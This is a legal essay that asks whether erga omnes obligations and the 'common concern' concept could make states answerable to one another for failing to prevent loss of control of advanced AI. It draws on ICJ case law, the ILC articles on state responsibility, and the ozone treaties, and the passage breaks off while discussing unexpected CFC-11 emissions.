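# Common concern of humankind and obligations owed to all states, applied to the risk of losing control of AI

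## Who may complain when a state breaks international law

In international law, a "common concern of humankind" is a problem in which all states have a legitimate interest, even if its causes lie inside one state's territory. Governments wrote the phrase into the 1992 United Nations climate treaty. An obligation *erga omnes* (Latin for "towards all") is a duty that a state owes to the international community as a whole, so every other state has a legal interest in its performance. The ban on genocide is the standard example. Both ideas depart from an older view, in which a breach of international law concerned only the state that committed it and the state it harmed. Whether they cover the risk that people lose control of advanced AI systems depends a good deal on how that older view works and where it stops applying.

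### Treaties and custom

International law has no legislature. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the United Nations' court for disputes between states, takes its rules mainly from treaties and custom, which come first in the list of sources in Article 38 of the *Statute of the International Court of Justice*. A treaty is a written agreement that binds the states that join it. A state that stays out of a treaty on AI owes nothing under it, which is a problem if that state has the data centres.

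Custom is unwritten and binds states generally, whether or not they have signed a treaty, though a state that persistently objected while a rule was forming may be exempt from it. According to the Peace Palace Library in The Hague, custom develops in a more informal and decentralised way than treaty law. Anyone who asserts a customary rule must show that states generally behave in a certain way and that they accept the behaviour as a matter of legal right or obligation. Lawyers call this acceptance *opinio juris*.

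The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts that codifies and develops international law, requires separate evidence of state practice and of *opinio juris*, the belief that the law requires or allows the practice, in its *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law, with commentaries* (2018). Practice without *opinio juris* is only a usage. For example, governments almost everywhere roll out red carpets for visiting presidents, but nobody thinks the law requires it. A belief that something is or ought to be the law, with no practice behind it, is "mere aspiration". In the *Asylum* case of 1950, between Colombia and Peru, the ICJ considered whether a regional custom let a state granting asylum in its embassy decide for itself whether the fugitive qualified. The court could not discern a rule because what states had done and said was too contradictory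 and too influenced by political expediency.

A considered statement by a senior minister is stronger evidence than a remark made in the heat of the moment, and conduct that disadvantages the state itself is more likely to reflect a sense of legal duty. Prohibitions are harder to prove because the practice consists mostly of states not doing something, and one has to ask why they abstained.

The conduct of private actors does not create customary international law, though it may help in assessing what states do. An AI company's safety policy is therefore not state practice, however many companies adopt one. A statute that requires companies to have such a policy is the practice of the state that enacted it. But because governments often regulate for purely domestic reasons, the statute is evidence of custom only if the state can be shown to have thought international law had a bearing on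 the matter.

### What follows from a breach

International lawyers divide the law into primary and secondary rules. Primary rules set out what states must do, such as protect foreign embassies. Secondary rules determine when a failure to meet an obligation counts as the state's own, what the state must do to make amends, and who may complain. The standard statement of the secondary rules is the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001). Roberto Ago, the Italian jurist who gave the project its structure, insisted on separating the two kinds of rules because defining an obligation is a different task from deciding whether a state has violated it and what the consequences should be.

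The articles are not a treaty. As Bodansky and Crook recount in *The ILC's State Responsibility Articles*, the UN General Assembly commended them to the attention of governments in December 2001 and left open what to do with them next. The Commission described its work as part codification and part progressive development, so a given article may record either settled law or where the Commission thought the law was going.

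Under the articles, a state commits a wrongful act when conduct attributable to it breaches one of its international obligations. The conduct can be an omission. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, the ICJ held Albania responsible because it knew, or must have known, of mines in its waters and did not warn passing ships. The articles do not require intent to harm or actual damage unless the primary rule in question does. If a treaty obliges its parties to enact a uniform law, a party that never does so is in breach, whether or not anyone can show a loss.

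The traditional view, which the International Law Commission associates with the Italian jurist Dionisio Anzilotti, was that a wrongful act creates a legal relationship between exactly two states, in which the wrongdoer owes reparation and the victim has the right to demand it. The Permanent Court of International Justice, the ICJ's predecessor, wrote in 1938 that responsibility arises "immediately as between the two States".

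Letting only the injured state complain was sensible for most of international law, and it still is. If a state lets a mob into a foreign embassy, or breaks a promise to its neighbour about a shared river, there is an obvious victim, which can press the claim, settle it or drop it. Outsiders with their own motives stay out. The rule works badly when the obvious victim cannot or will not act. A weak state may not dare to complain. A government that abuses its own population wrongs no other state in particular, so on the old view no other state had a claim.

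The modern term for the victim is the "injured state", which the 2001 articles define narrowly. A state is injured if the wrongdoer owed the duty to it individually, as under a bilateral treaty. If the duty is owed to a group of states, or to all states, one of them is injured only if the breach specially affects it or radically changes the position of every other state bound by the same duty. The Commission's example of a specially affected state is one whose beaches or coastal fisheries suffer when another state unlawfully pollutes the high seas. Its example of a breach that changes every state's position is the breach of a disarmament treaty, since each party limits its weapons only because the others do.

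An injured state can invoke responsibility, which means formally claiming that another state has broken its duty and must stop or make amends. Any government may protest by criticising another for breaking the law or calling on it to comply, and the Commission saw no general need for it to show a special title or interest first. But a state needs a more specific entitlement to claim compensation, file a case or take countermeasures (otherwise unlawful acts meant to make the wrongdoer stop). The question of who may complain is therefore about complaints with legal consequences.

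International law began to move away from the two-party model after 1970, when the ICJ remarked in *Barcelona Traction* that states owe some obligations to the international community as a whole. The 2001 articles on state responsibility therefore let uninjured states invoke another state's responsibility for breaching such obligations.

### Duty, beneficiary and court

The law separates three questions that arguments about global risks often conflate. The first is whether a duty exists, which depends on primary rules found in treaty or custom. The second is to whom the state owes that duty, which largely determines standing, the legal right to bring a particular complaint. The third is whether a court has jurisdiction to hear the case, which for the ICJ depends on the consent of the states involved.

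A favourable answer to one of these questions does not settle the others. The clearest example is a case about East Timor, which Indonesia had occupied in 1975. Portugal, the former colonial power, sued Australia for making a treaty with Indonesia over oil and gas in the sea between Australia and East Timor. Portugal argued that this disregarded the Timorese people's right to self-determination. The ICJ (1995) agreed that this right has an *erga omnes* character, but it did not rule on Australia's conduct because it would first have had to judge Indonesia, which was not a party to the case. According to the United Nations' *Case Concerning East Timor*, a summary of the judgment, the Court called the *erga omnes* character of a norm and the rule of consent to jurisdiction "two different things", so the importance of the duty could not replace Indonesia's consent.

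The separation can also protect claimants. In *Legality of Use of Force*, one of the cases that Yugoslavia brought against NATO members over the 1999 bombing, the ICJ (2004) found that the applicant had no access to the Court. It added that states remain responsible for their unlawful acts whether or not the Court has jurisdiction. A duty still binds a state when no court can enforce it, and another state can rely on it in negotiations or in a formal claim. The International Law Commission likewise left the jurisdiction of courts out of its articles.

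A powerful state may have legal duties concerning its AI industry even if no court could try it for breaching them. But the interest every state has in avoiding an AI catastrophe is not enough to establish that any state has a duty to prevent one.

### Why loss of control strains the two-party model

Loss of control means a situation in which AI systems act outside human control and people cannot readily regain it. Published definitions vary widely, and even the two most widely accepted, in the International AI Safety Report and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, do not match. This is a particular problem for lawyers, because a duty to prevent loss of control needs a reasonably firm definition of it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* (February 2026) grades severity on a scale. At Level 5, corrective measures no longer work, the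 human, economic and security harm is large, and few options for containment remain. Researchers now treat measuring the risk as a subject of its own, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives it a separate section.

The traditional model is hard to apply to such an event from the start, because the developer is usually a private company and international law does not treat the conduct of private persons as the conduct of their state. After gunmen killed members of an international boundary commission on Greek soil in 1923, a committee of jurists advised the League of Nations that a state answers for such a crime only if it neglected reasonable measures to prevent it or pursue the criminals. The International Law Commission applies the same reasoning to embassies. A host government is not responsible for the private individuals who seize one,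 but is responsible if it fails to take the necessary steps to protect the building or regain control of it.

A complaint about loss of control would therefore have to concern a failure to act by the government of the host state, meaning the state where the developer builds or runs the most capable systems. The most likely basis is a state's duty under customary international law to use all available means to stop activities under its control from causing significant harm beyond its borders.

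In *International Law for a Fragile World* (April 2026), Sayapin argues that AI loosens the link between human decision, operational control and legally attributable outcomes. In his view, harm arises from interactions among code, data, institutions and infrastructure, so attribution remains possible in form but loses much of its substance. That seems right for some of his examples, such as flash crashes in which many firms' trading algorithms set one another off. It is less convincing for a single laboratory that loses control of a model it trained in its own data centre. In that case, the company and the government that could have inspected it are both known, and the embassy reasoning applies with little stretching, though it would be hard to establish how much care the government owed.

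Losing control of AI developed in one state could, in the worst case, harm every state. But a state counts as specially affected only if the harm sets it apart from the generality of states to which the wrongdoer owes the duty. If the wrongdoer breached only a collective duty, a disaster that struck all countries alike would specially affect none of them, and so could leave fewer injured states than an oil spill. The disarmament route might help, since a limit on AI development that each state observed only because the others did would be the same kind of duty as disarmament. But the Commission expected such duties to arise mostly under treaties and wanted to keep the category narrow.

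Reparation also assumes that a claimant, a wrongdoer able to pay, and institutions to handle the claim will still exist after the breach. In the most severe cases, none of these can safely be assumed. Sayapin is more convincing on this point, arguing that law which applies only after a breach "arrives too late" where harm may be irreversible, and that states should instead owe a continuous duty to assess and manage risk in advance.

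Under existing law, a state can breach an obligation without causing damage. Whether it does so as soon as it fails to act, or only after a further event, depends on the primary rule. If the rule requires a host state to supervise its developers, another state could object while the systems were still under control. If the host state is in breach only once harm occurs, the right to complain may come too late to be useful. The Institute for Security and Technology expects loss of control to emerge gradually. If so, there would be time for an early complaint to do some good.

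For AI, the question is whether states already have, or could create, a duty to prevent loss of control that a host state owes to every other state, and how a state that has so far suffered no harm could use it. Calling loss of control a "common concern" identifies it as a shared problem, so a host state can no longer dismiss foreign interest in its laboratories as meddling. Calling a duty "*erga omnes*" means that a state owes it to all other states, but the duty must exist first. Climate treaties call climate change a common concern, and the ICJ's 2025 advisory opinion treated the customary duty to prevent significant harm to the climate system as one that states owe to all. Neither term settles whether a host state has to license a training run or send inspectors into a laboratory, which would take a primary rule, meaning one that sets out what states must do.

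## Obligations owed to all states, 1966 to 2005

The rule that a state may complain of a breach that has not harmed it developed over about forty years, beginning with a case that two African states lost in 1966. Later development came mostly from a remark that the International Court of Justice did not need to make to decide the case before it, and from texts that are not treaties. That history helps explain why lawyers now widely accept the rule but still disagree about which duties it covers.

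### South West Africa

South West Africa, now Namibia, was a German colony until the First World War. In 1920 the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, put South Africa in charge of it under a mandate that required South Africa to promote the well-being of the inhabitants. South Africa extended apartheid to the territory, and after the Second World War it refused to accept UN supervision. The ICJ advised in 1950 that the mandate was still in force and that the UN could supervise it, but the ICJ's advisory opinions are not legally binding.

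Ethiopia and Liberia, two of the few African states that had belonged to the League, sued South Africa in 1960. Neither claimed that South Africa had harmed it or its citizens. They relied on a clause that allowed League members to go to court over disputes about the mandate's interpretation or application. According to the ICJ's overview of the case, *South West Africa (Liberia v. South Africa)*, the judges joined the two claims in 1961, rejected South Africa's four preliminary objections in December 1962, and heard arguments and testimony from March to November 1965.

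In 1962 a majority of the court accepted that League members had a legal interest in how South Africa treated the inhabitants. By 1966 the court's membership had changed. The ICJ (1966) split seven to seven, and its president, Sir Percy Spender, used his casting vote against the applicants, Ethiopia and Liberia. The court held that they had no legal right or interest of their own in the subject of their claim.

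The majority reached this result by dividing the mandate's provisions into two kinds. A League member could sue over provisions that benefited its own nationals, such as the freedom of its missionaries to work in the territory. But South Africa owed its duties towards the inhabitants to the League as an institution, so no individual member could enforce them, and after the League dissolved, nobody could. When Ethiopia and Liberia pressed this point, the majority replied that rights "cannot be presumed to exist merely because it might seem desirable". It considered their case an *actio popularis*, a claim that any member of a community may bring in the public interest, which some national legal systems allowed but international law did not.

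Among the dissenters, Wellington Koo would have let League members seek judicial protection for the inhabitants as a last resort. Sir Louis Mbanefo, whom the two applicants had appointed to the bench, objected that the majority had left South Africa without any enforceable obligation under those parts of the mandate. Reaction outside the Court was bitter. In a debate published by AALCO, an intergovernmental body of Asian and African states on international law, Pakistan's delegate said that he had not read the full judgment but that his government and people were "thoroughly disappointed".

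The majority's position was narrower than its reputation suggests, since it did not deny that a state could have a legal interest in a duty that protects other people. Spender and Sir Gerald Fitzmaurice, who voted with him, had written in 1962 that a party to a treaty may have such an interest even when a breach has not affected it directly. But they thought the treaty had to confer the right clearly, and that the mandate had not. So even on the 1966 majority's view of the law, states could create such a right by agreement, including in a treaty on AI.

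### The remark in Barcelona Traction

The modern doctrine rests on two paragraphs that the ICJ wrote less than four years later in *Barcelona Traction, Light and Power Company, Limited* (1970), a judgment about the shareholders of an electricity business.

Barcelona Traction was a holding company, incorporated in Toronto in 1911, whose subsidiaries supplied most of Catalonia's electricity when the Spanish Civil War broke out. The war interrupted interest payments on its bonds, and afterwards the Spanish authorities refused to release the foreign currency it needed to resume payments on the sterling ones. In February 1948 three Spaniards who had recently bought some of these bonds asked a court in Reus to declare the company bankrupt, which it did three days later. Trustees then cancelled the subsidiaries' shares, which were outside Spain, issued new ones, and in 1952 sold the whole business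 to a newly formed Spanish company. Belgium maintained that Belgians had owned 88% of Barcelona Traction and demanded $78 million for the loss.

The Court rejected the claim by fifteen votes to one without deciding whether Spain had done anything wrong. A company is a legal person distinct from its shareholders, so an unlawful act against it infringes its rights but not theirs, even if it harms their interests. The right to take up the company's case belonged to Canada, which had pressed Spain for several years and then stopped. Belgium argued that its own claim was the only remaining chance of redress. The judges answered that Canada was still free to act and that nobody who has a right is obliged to use it. They also worried that letting every shareholder's government sue would create "an atmosphere of confusion and insecurity in international economic relations".

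So the decision itself was about as strict on who may complain as *South West Africa* had been. The famous passage comes earlier, in paragraph 33, where the judges distinguished the duties a state takes on when it admits foreign nationals or investments from its obligations "towards the international community as a whole". They wrote that obligations to the whole community are by their very nature "the concern of all States". Because of "the importance of the rights involved", every state had a legal interest in seeing those rights protected. The judges called these duties obligations *erga omnes*.

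According to paragraph 34, such obligations arise, for example, from the bans on aggression and genocide and from the rules on "the basic rights of the human person", such as those against slavery and racial discrimination. The Court said that some of these protections had become part of general international law and that others came from treaties with universal or nearly universal membership. The only authority it cited was its 1951 advisory opinion on the Genocide Convention, where it had written that the parties "merely have, one and all, a common interest".

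In paragraph 35 the judges explained that duties about the treatment of foreign investors "are not of the same category", so Belgium had to show that Spain had infringed a right belonging to Belgium. It could not, because the right was Canada's. The reasoning leads to this result without paragraphs 33 and 34. Lawyers call such remarks *obiter dicta*, and they have less authority than the reasoning that supports a decision.

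The judges in *Barcelona Traction* did not say why they included the passage on obligations owed to all states, but the usual explanation is that they were making amends for the Court's 1966 judgment in *South West Africa*. This is plausible because Ethiopia and Liberia had complained in that case of racial discrimination, which is on the judges' list, and five of the seven dissenters were still on the Court in 1970.

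The passage leaves unclear what a state can do with its legal interest. Rosalyn Higgins, a later member of the Court, took it to be about standing to sue. Xue Hanqin, also a later member, has pointed out that the Court did not address standing when it introduced the term. Paragraph 91 of the same judgment supports her caution. There the ICJ observed that, on the universal level, human rights treaties do not give states the capacity to protect victims "irrespective of their nationality". Such protection existed only regionally. Under the European Convention on Human Rights, for instance, any party may lodge a complaint against any other, whatever the victim's nationality.

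The two passages are hard to reconcile. One could read paragraph 91 as a limit on paragraph 34, so that all states have an interest in basic human rights but may sue only if a treaty lets them. Or one could confine paragraph 91 to ordinary human rights, such as the fair hearing that Belgium said the Spanish courts had denied, and leave the gravest violations under paragraph 34. The second reading gives more weight to the word "basic", but paragraph 91 refers back to paragraph 34 without making that distinction. On either reading, the judgment is weak authority for letting an uninjured state sue over any duty it considers important.

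### Nuclear Tests

Australia and New Zealand soon tried to use the remark in court. France had been testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere above its Pacific territories since 1966. It had not joined the 1963 treaty that banned such tests, so when the two governments sued in May 1973, they had to rely on other rules, chiefly customary international law.

Australia and New Zealand each claimed an injury of their own, arguing that the radioactive fallout landing on their territory without their consent infringed their sovereignty. Australia also argued that it shared with every other state a right to be free from atmospheric nuclear tests, and New Zealand argued that all members of the international community had a right to an environment free of unjustified radioactive contamination. If France owed every state a duty to respect these rights, either applicant could have sued even if no fallout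 had reached it.

France denied that the Court had jurisdiction and did not appear. In June 1973 the Court ordered it, as an interim measure, to avoid tests that deposited fallout on the applicants' territory. France tested again in 1973 and 1974, but during 1974 its president and ministers publicly announced that that year's atmospheric tests would be the last. In December 1974 the Court held, by nine votes to six, that these statements were legally binding on France and that the applicants' claims therefore no longer had any object. It did not decide whether customary law prohibited atmospheric testing, or whether every state could complain of it. The majority did describe the French statements as made *erga omnes*, but it meant that France had made its promise to the world at large.

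Four dissenting judges would have heard the argument. They thought the court should consider together whether a rule against atmospheric testing existed and whether each state had a claim under it, because the content of any such rule would show who could claim. In their view, the Barcelona Traction remark was enough to make the second question a proper subject of litigation. Federico de Castro, who also dissented, thought Australia had no right to act as spokesman for the international community. Among the early cases, this is the closest parallel to AI, because a government was operating a hazardous technology on its own territory, for reasons of national security, and had stayed out of the treaty that restricted it.

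### From a remark to a rule

The International Law Commission turned the idea into a general rule in its articles on state responsibility. Two of the rapporteurs who led the project had taken part in Barcelona Traction. Roberto Ago had been one of Spain's counsel, and his successor, Willem Riphagen, had been the judge Belgium chose and the only one to dissent.

Masahiko Asada's *Identification and legal consequences of obligations erga omnes in international law*, a proposal for new work that the Commission printed in its 2025 report, traces how the wording changed between drafts. In 1996 the Commission had a category of "international crimes", breaches of duties essential to the fundamental interests of the international community, and it treated every other state as injured by such a crime. By 2000 it had replaced this category with serious breaches of obligations to the international community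 as a whole. In the final text of 2001, Articles 40 and 41, on serious breaches, apply only to peremptory norms, the rules from which no treaty may depart. Article 48 separately covers the right of uninjured states to complain, which does not require a serious breach.

Dropping the idea that every state is injured mattered because an injured state has the full set of remedies, including compensation for its own losses and countermeasures. If one breach gave every state all of these, the wrongdoer could face nearly two hundred separate demands. The 2001 articles therefore deal with injured states and other states separately. Article 42 covers injured states in the narrow sense: direct victims, specially affected states, and all the states bound by a duty of the disarmament type.

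Article 48 covers everyone else. In the wording of the UN General Assembly's *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), "any State other than an injured State" may invoke responsibility in two situations:

- The wrongdoer owes the duty to a group of states that includes the complaining state, and the duty protects a collective interest of the group.
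- The wrongdoer owes the duty to the international community as a whole.

The Commission avoided the term *erga omnes* here, but according to its commentary it adopted the essence of the Court's 1970 statement.

A state that qualifies may demand that the wrongdoer stop and give assurances and guarantees of non-repetition. It may also demand reparation, but only in the interest of the injured state or of the beneficiaries of the duty. If a state unlawfully dumps toxic waste in the high seas and ruins a coastal neighbour's fishery, the neighbour is specially affected and can claim for its lost catch under Article 42. A landlocked country on another continent has lost nothing, but under Article 48 it can still demand that the dumping stop, ask for guarantees that it will not start again, and call on the polluter to compensate the neighbour, though it cannot claim money for itself. If the waste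 drifts away from every coast and injures no state, the landlocked country can still demand that the dumping stop. The commentary treats this list of demands as exhaustive. Article 54 deliberately leaves open whether such a state may also take countermeasures.

Some of this was new law. According to the Commission's commentary, the demand for reparation on behalf of others involves a measure of progressive development, and James Crawford, the last rapporteur, later acknowledged that Article 48 owed more to principle than to established practice. Asada asks whether the whole list has since become custom, and raises three other questions that the articles and their commentary do not clearly answer: whether an uninjured state can still complain if the injured one has waived its claim, whether one government may seek compensation for the victims after another has asked only for the breach to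 stop, and whether an uninjured state that wins compensation in court must hand the money over.

The line between Articles 42 and 48 is also unclear. The Commission's commentary gives treaties creating nuclear-weapon-free zones as an example under both. Some scholars consider this a mistake, since a state cannot be both injured and uninjured by the same breach. Others reply that a disarmament duty can belong to both classes, and Crawford at one stage treated disarmament-type duties as a subcategory of those owed to all parties to a treaty. The classification would matter for a treaty that limited AI development on the disarmament model, because it determines whether every party has the remedies of an injured state or only the shorter list in Article 48.

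The Institut de Droit International, a private association of international lawyers founded in 1873, took up the subject in Kraków four years after the Commission finished. Its resolution, *Obligations Erga Omnes in International Law* (2005), has six articles and is not binding, but it is clearer than the Commission's text in several places. It defines an obligation *erga omnes* as one that a state owes to the international community because of that community's "common values and its concern for compliance", and whose breach allows every state to act. The definition also covers obligations owed to all the parties to a treaty. Every state to which the obligation is owed may claim cessation, and reparation for the state, entity or individual specially affected. The resolution does not mention guarantees of non-repetition, but it introduces these two claims with "in particular", so the list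 is not exhaustive.

The 2001 articles have no express rule about standing in litigation. The Institut de Droit International supplied one, under which a state that is owed such a duty has standing before the ICJ if there is a "jurisdictional link" between it and the state that owes the duty. The Court still needs the consent of the states involved, but an applicant with this link need not show any injury of its own.

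The preamble lists duties that, by "wide consensus", reflect the fundamental values of the international community. The duties concerning aggression, genocide and basic human rights come from the 1970 judgment. The preamble adds duties concerning self-determination and "the environment of common spaces", meaning places outside any state's territory, such as the high seas. This last item extends the list beyond atrocities and the use of force to environmental damage, often a by-product of ordinary industry.

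### Erga omnes, erga omnes partes and peremptory norms

The terms *erga omnes* and *erga omnes partes*, both in use by 2005, are easy to confuse. A state owes an obligation *erga omnes* to the whole international community under general international law, as with the duty to protect the environment of the high seas. An obligation *erga omnes partes* comes from a treaty, and a state owes it only to the other parties. For example, under the UN Convention against Torture, a party that finds a suspected torturer on its territory must investigate and then either prosecute or extradite the suspect. If it does neither, any other party may complain, but a state outside the convention cannot rely on this duty.

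A peremptory norm, or *jus cogens*, is a rule, such as the ban on genocide, from which states may not depart even by agreement. If two governments made a treaty to destroy a minority living on both sides of their border, the treaty would be void under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. According to the International Law Commission, the idea of a peremptory norm emphasizes a rule's priority over other rules, while the idea of an obligation to the whole community emphasizes the legal interest of all states in compliance.

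The same duty can fall under more than one heading. States owe the duty not to commit genocide to all states, and also to each other as parties to the Genocide Convention. The duty is also peremptory, meaning that states cannot contract out of it. Every example the Court gave in 1970 would now count as peremptory, so some scholars have concluded that obligations *erga omnes* and peremptory norms are the same. Asada quotes Antonio Cassese's view that they "inextricably coincide". Bruno Simma thought that they could differ in theory but found it hard to think of an obligation *erga omnes* that was not also peremptory. Linos-Alexander Sicilianos pictured two concentric circles, with peremptory norms in the smaller one and obligations *erga omnes* in the larger.

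If Cassese were right, a duty to keep AI under control would have to be peremptory, like the ban on genocide, before an uninjured state could complain about a breach under general international law. The Commission took the opposite view in 2022, writing that all peremptory norms give rise to obligations *erga omnes* but that not all obligations *erga omnes* arise from peremptory norms. It gave rules on common spaces as its example. The Commission's view seems better, because a state can owe a duty to all others even if all states could agree to change it. Rules on the use of the deep seabed seem to impose duties of this kind.

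### How to tell which duties qualify

If a state breaches a duty owed to all states, any other state may be able to sue it and perhaps take countermeasures against it. Asada warns that international relations could become unstable if nobody knows which duties these are. The texts of 2001 and 2005 are of limited help. Article 48 applies to duties owed to the international community as a whole, but it contains no test for identifying them. Féliz de Jesús (2012), in *Obligations Erga Omnes as Multilateral Obligations in International Law*, found little agreement on how such obligations come about or how to identify them. The proposal in the Commission's 2025 report shows that there is still little agreement.

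One approach is to identify obligations *erga omnes* by the importance of the duty. The Court relied on importance in 1970, the criterion fits all the examples, and later judges have often repeated it. But it does not settle doubtful cases, because importance is a matter of degree and the Court has not said how much is enough. The Court has also not made clear whether it is weighing the rights of other states or those of the people whom the duty protects. Gaetano Arangio-Ruiz, who was rapporteur between Riphagen and Crawford, objected that importance is what distinguishes peremptory norms, and that obligations *erga omnes* need a different criterion.

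His own criterion was structural, and he called it "legal indivisibility". Many duties in treaties with numerous parties are bundles of separate duties between pairs of states. A government that protects the French embassy but neglects the Japanese one has kept its duty to France and broken its duty to Japan. The duty not to pollute the high seas cannot be divided this way, because a government that breaks it does so towards every state at once. It therefore makes sense that every state should be able to object. Such a breach also often injures no state in particular, so if only injured states could complain, nobody could. The Court refused to fill that kind of gap in 1966, although it relied on similar reasoning in later cases under the torture and genocide conventions.

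This test is easier to apply than a test of importance, but it gives odd results. Aggression comes first on the Court's list, yet a state can attack one neighbour and leave the others alone, so the ban on aggression divides quite easily into duties between pairs of states. The test could also include many duties that nobody regards as fundamental. If an environmental treaty requires annual reports, each party owes its report to all the others together, but most scholars do not think that every late report should entitle each of them to sue.

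Under a different approach, a duty is *erga omnes* if states have agreed, by treaty or through practice and *opinio juris*, that all of them may insist on it. The 1966 majority applied a strict version when it required a clear grant of the right. Judge Xue has argued along similar lines that the states which drafted the torture and genocide conventions never meant to let uninjured parties sue. This approach is attractive because it leaves states to settle who may complain, as they settle other questions of international law. But governments rarely say to whom they owe a duty. A test that required them to say so would probably have excluded most of the examples the Court gave in 1970, when the judges cited no state practice.

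The Court has relied mainly on importance and the idea of a common interest. According to Chen (2026), *Implications of the ICJ's Advisory Opinion on Climate Change*, the judges used these two considerations to identify treaty duties of this kind in 2025. They did not use the structural or gap-filling arguments, and may have begun to ask whether a duty is one of the main obligations of its treaty. On customary law, the international lawyer Priya Urs found it striking that the only authority the Court cited for calling the duty to prevent harm *erga omnes* was the Commission's commentary on peremptory norms.

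It may be best to treat importance and structure as reasons why states would accept that a duty is owed to all, and their acceptance as what makes it law. The Court uses a looser method, which makes it easier to add new duties to the list, but a government that rejects the classification can fairly object that its consent was never sought. The choice of test matters for a duty to keep advanced AI under human control. One can argue without any evidence of state practice that the interests involved are important, and that a host state could not control its AI systems for the benefit of some countries and not others. Whether states accept that they owe such a duty to all is a question of fact, and the evidence has to come from what governments have said and done.

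## Common concern in the ozone and climate treaties, 1985 to 2015

The phrase "common concern" entered international law through a UN General Assembly resolution on climate change, *Protection of global climate for present and future generations of mankind* (1988). Governments had already made two treaties to protect the ozone layer, and neither contains the phrase. The ozone treaties went on to eliminate nearly all of the chemicals they first targeted, while greenhouse gas emissions kept rising under climate treaties that do contain it. Governments negotiating a treaty on loss of control of AI would have to decide how much effort to spend on such wording, and this contrast is a rough test of what it contributes.

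### How the ozone treaties work

Manufacturers once used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) widely in refrigerators, aerosol cans and insulating foam. These gases drift up into the stratosphere and destroy ozone, which shields the Earth's surface from ultraviolet light. Because the gases mix through the whole atmosphere, a country cannot protect the ozone above it by cutting only its own emissions.

The *Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* (1985) was a cautious first response to ozone depletion, adopted two months before British scientists reported the ozone hole over Antarctica. It sets no limit on any chemical. Each party must, according to its means and capabilities, cooperate in research, exchange information and take "appropriate measures" against activities that harm the ozone layer or are likely to. The preamble refers to human health and the environment, and to each state's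 responsibility to ensure that activities under its control do not damage other states or areas beyond national jurisdiction. The wording on state responsibility follows older language about cross-border harm, extended to places such as the high seas.

The limits came with the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987), which does not use the phrase either. Sánchez Castillo (2020), in *International law and the sustainable governance of shared natural resources*, lists five treaties in which the concept appears, and neither ozone treaty is among them. Even the 1988 resolution, which urged states to join both ozone treaties, applied the phrase only to climate change. Lawyers who now describe the ozone regime as a common-concern regime are applying the idea retrospectively. This makes sense, since ozone depletion affects every country and none can stop it alone, but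 the negotiators did not use the phrase, so it cannot explain what they achieved.

The Protocol limits how much of each chemical a party may produce and consume, and defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports. In 1987 the industrialised countries agreed only to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. As scientists found more severe ozone loss, the parties tightened the schedule. By 1992 they had agreed that industrialised countries would stop using these CFCs by 1996, except for a few essential uses.

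An unusual voting rule makes it easier to tighten the limits. If the parties cannot reach consensus, a two-thirds majority can change the limits on a chemical the Protocol already covers, as long as it includes majorities of both the developing countries and the other parties that vote. The decision normally takes effect six months after the parties receive notice, and it binds all of them, including those that voted against it. In practice the parties have made these adjustments by consensus, but a government that holds out knows that the others could outvote it. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the parties that accept it.

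The Protocol's trade rules restrict trade with states that have not joined. Parties had to ban imports of the main CFCs from non-parties starting in 1990 and exports to them starting in 1993, and they agreed to extend the import ban to products containing the chemicals. A non-party is exempt if it shows that it meets the same limits. As more countries joined, those outside had fewer places to buy CFCs or sell refrigerators, so staying out became expensive. The bans are not countermeasures, because a state that never joined the Protocol has not breached it. The parties agreed on the bans in advance, so no party had to show an injury or rely on a duty owed to all states to impose them.

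Developing countries that used little of the main chemicals, less than 0.3 kilograms per person a year, got ten extra years to comply. Since the early 1990s a Multilateral Fund, paid for by the industrialised parties, has covered the agreed extra costs of switching to substitutes. The Protocol acknowledges that developing countries' capacity to comply will depend on the money and technology they receive. If a developing country tells the secretariat that it cannot comply because this help has fallen short, the other parties may not start non-compliance proceedings against it until they have met to consider the problem.

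*Annex II* (1998), published by the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), sets out the non-compliance procedure. Any party that has "reservations" about how another is carrying out its obligations may write to the secretariat. It must supply corroborating information but does not have to show that it was harmed. The other party has three months to reply, or longer if the case requires. A committee of ten parties then looks for an "amicable solution" and sends its recommendations to the meeting of all the parties, which decides what to do. The committee may gather information inside a country only if that country invites it. A party can also report its own difficulties, and the secretariat can raise a case it comes across.

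In 1992, through UNEP's *Decision IV/5*, the parties adopted the procedure and a list of possible measures, which range from assistance to formal cautions to suspending some of a party's rights under the Protocol.

This arrangement avoids the argument that defeated Ethiopia and Liberia in *South West Africa*, because the parties expressly gave each other the right to complain. Ordinary dispute settlement is still available but much harder to use. Under the Vienna Convention, one party can take another to arbitration or to the ICJ only if both have accepted that method in advance or agree to it for the case. Otherwise it can insist only on conciliation, which ends in a recommendation.

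In its early years the procedure relied mainly on self-reporting and money. Victor (1996), in *The Early Operation and Effectiveness of the Montreal Protocol's Non-Compliance Procedure*, found that the committee at first spent most of its time on missing data. It asked 16 parties to explain why they had persistently failed to report. Four did not cooperate, but half of those it questioned produced some figures at or shortly before the meeting. Mauritania responded almost at once when it faced losing its money from the Multilateral Fund. The first formal cases, in 1995, concerned Belarus, Bulgaria, Poland, Russia and Ukraine, which had themselves reported difficulty meeting the deadlines. Three of them needed outside funding for costly projects, and the funder would pay only if the committee approved their plans.

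Victor concluded that the committee's influence was visible only where compliance was relatively easy, and that funding mattered more for developing countries. He noted that parties to environmental treaties had never used the formal dispute procedures, despite many breaches. The committee still handles mostly small cases. According to UNEP, 113 parties had submitted their 2025 figures by 17 July 2026, and the committee had three new cases of possible non-compliance for 2024 to consider.

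### The unexpected CFC-11 emissions

The hardest test of the system came from CFC-11, a gas used to make insulating foam. Developing countries had until 2010 to stop producing it, and governments had reported production close to zero since 2006. In May 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and colleagues reported in *Nature* that the amount in the atmosphere was falling only about half as fast as it had before 2012. They estimated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, plus or minus 5,000, or 25%.

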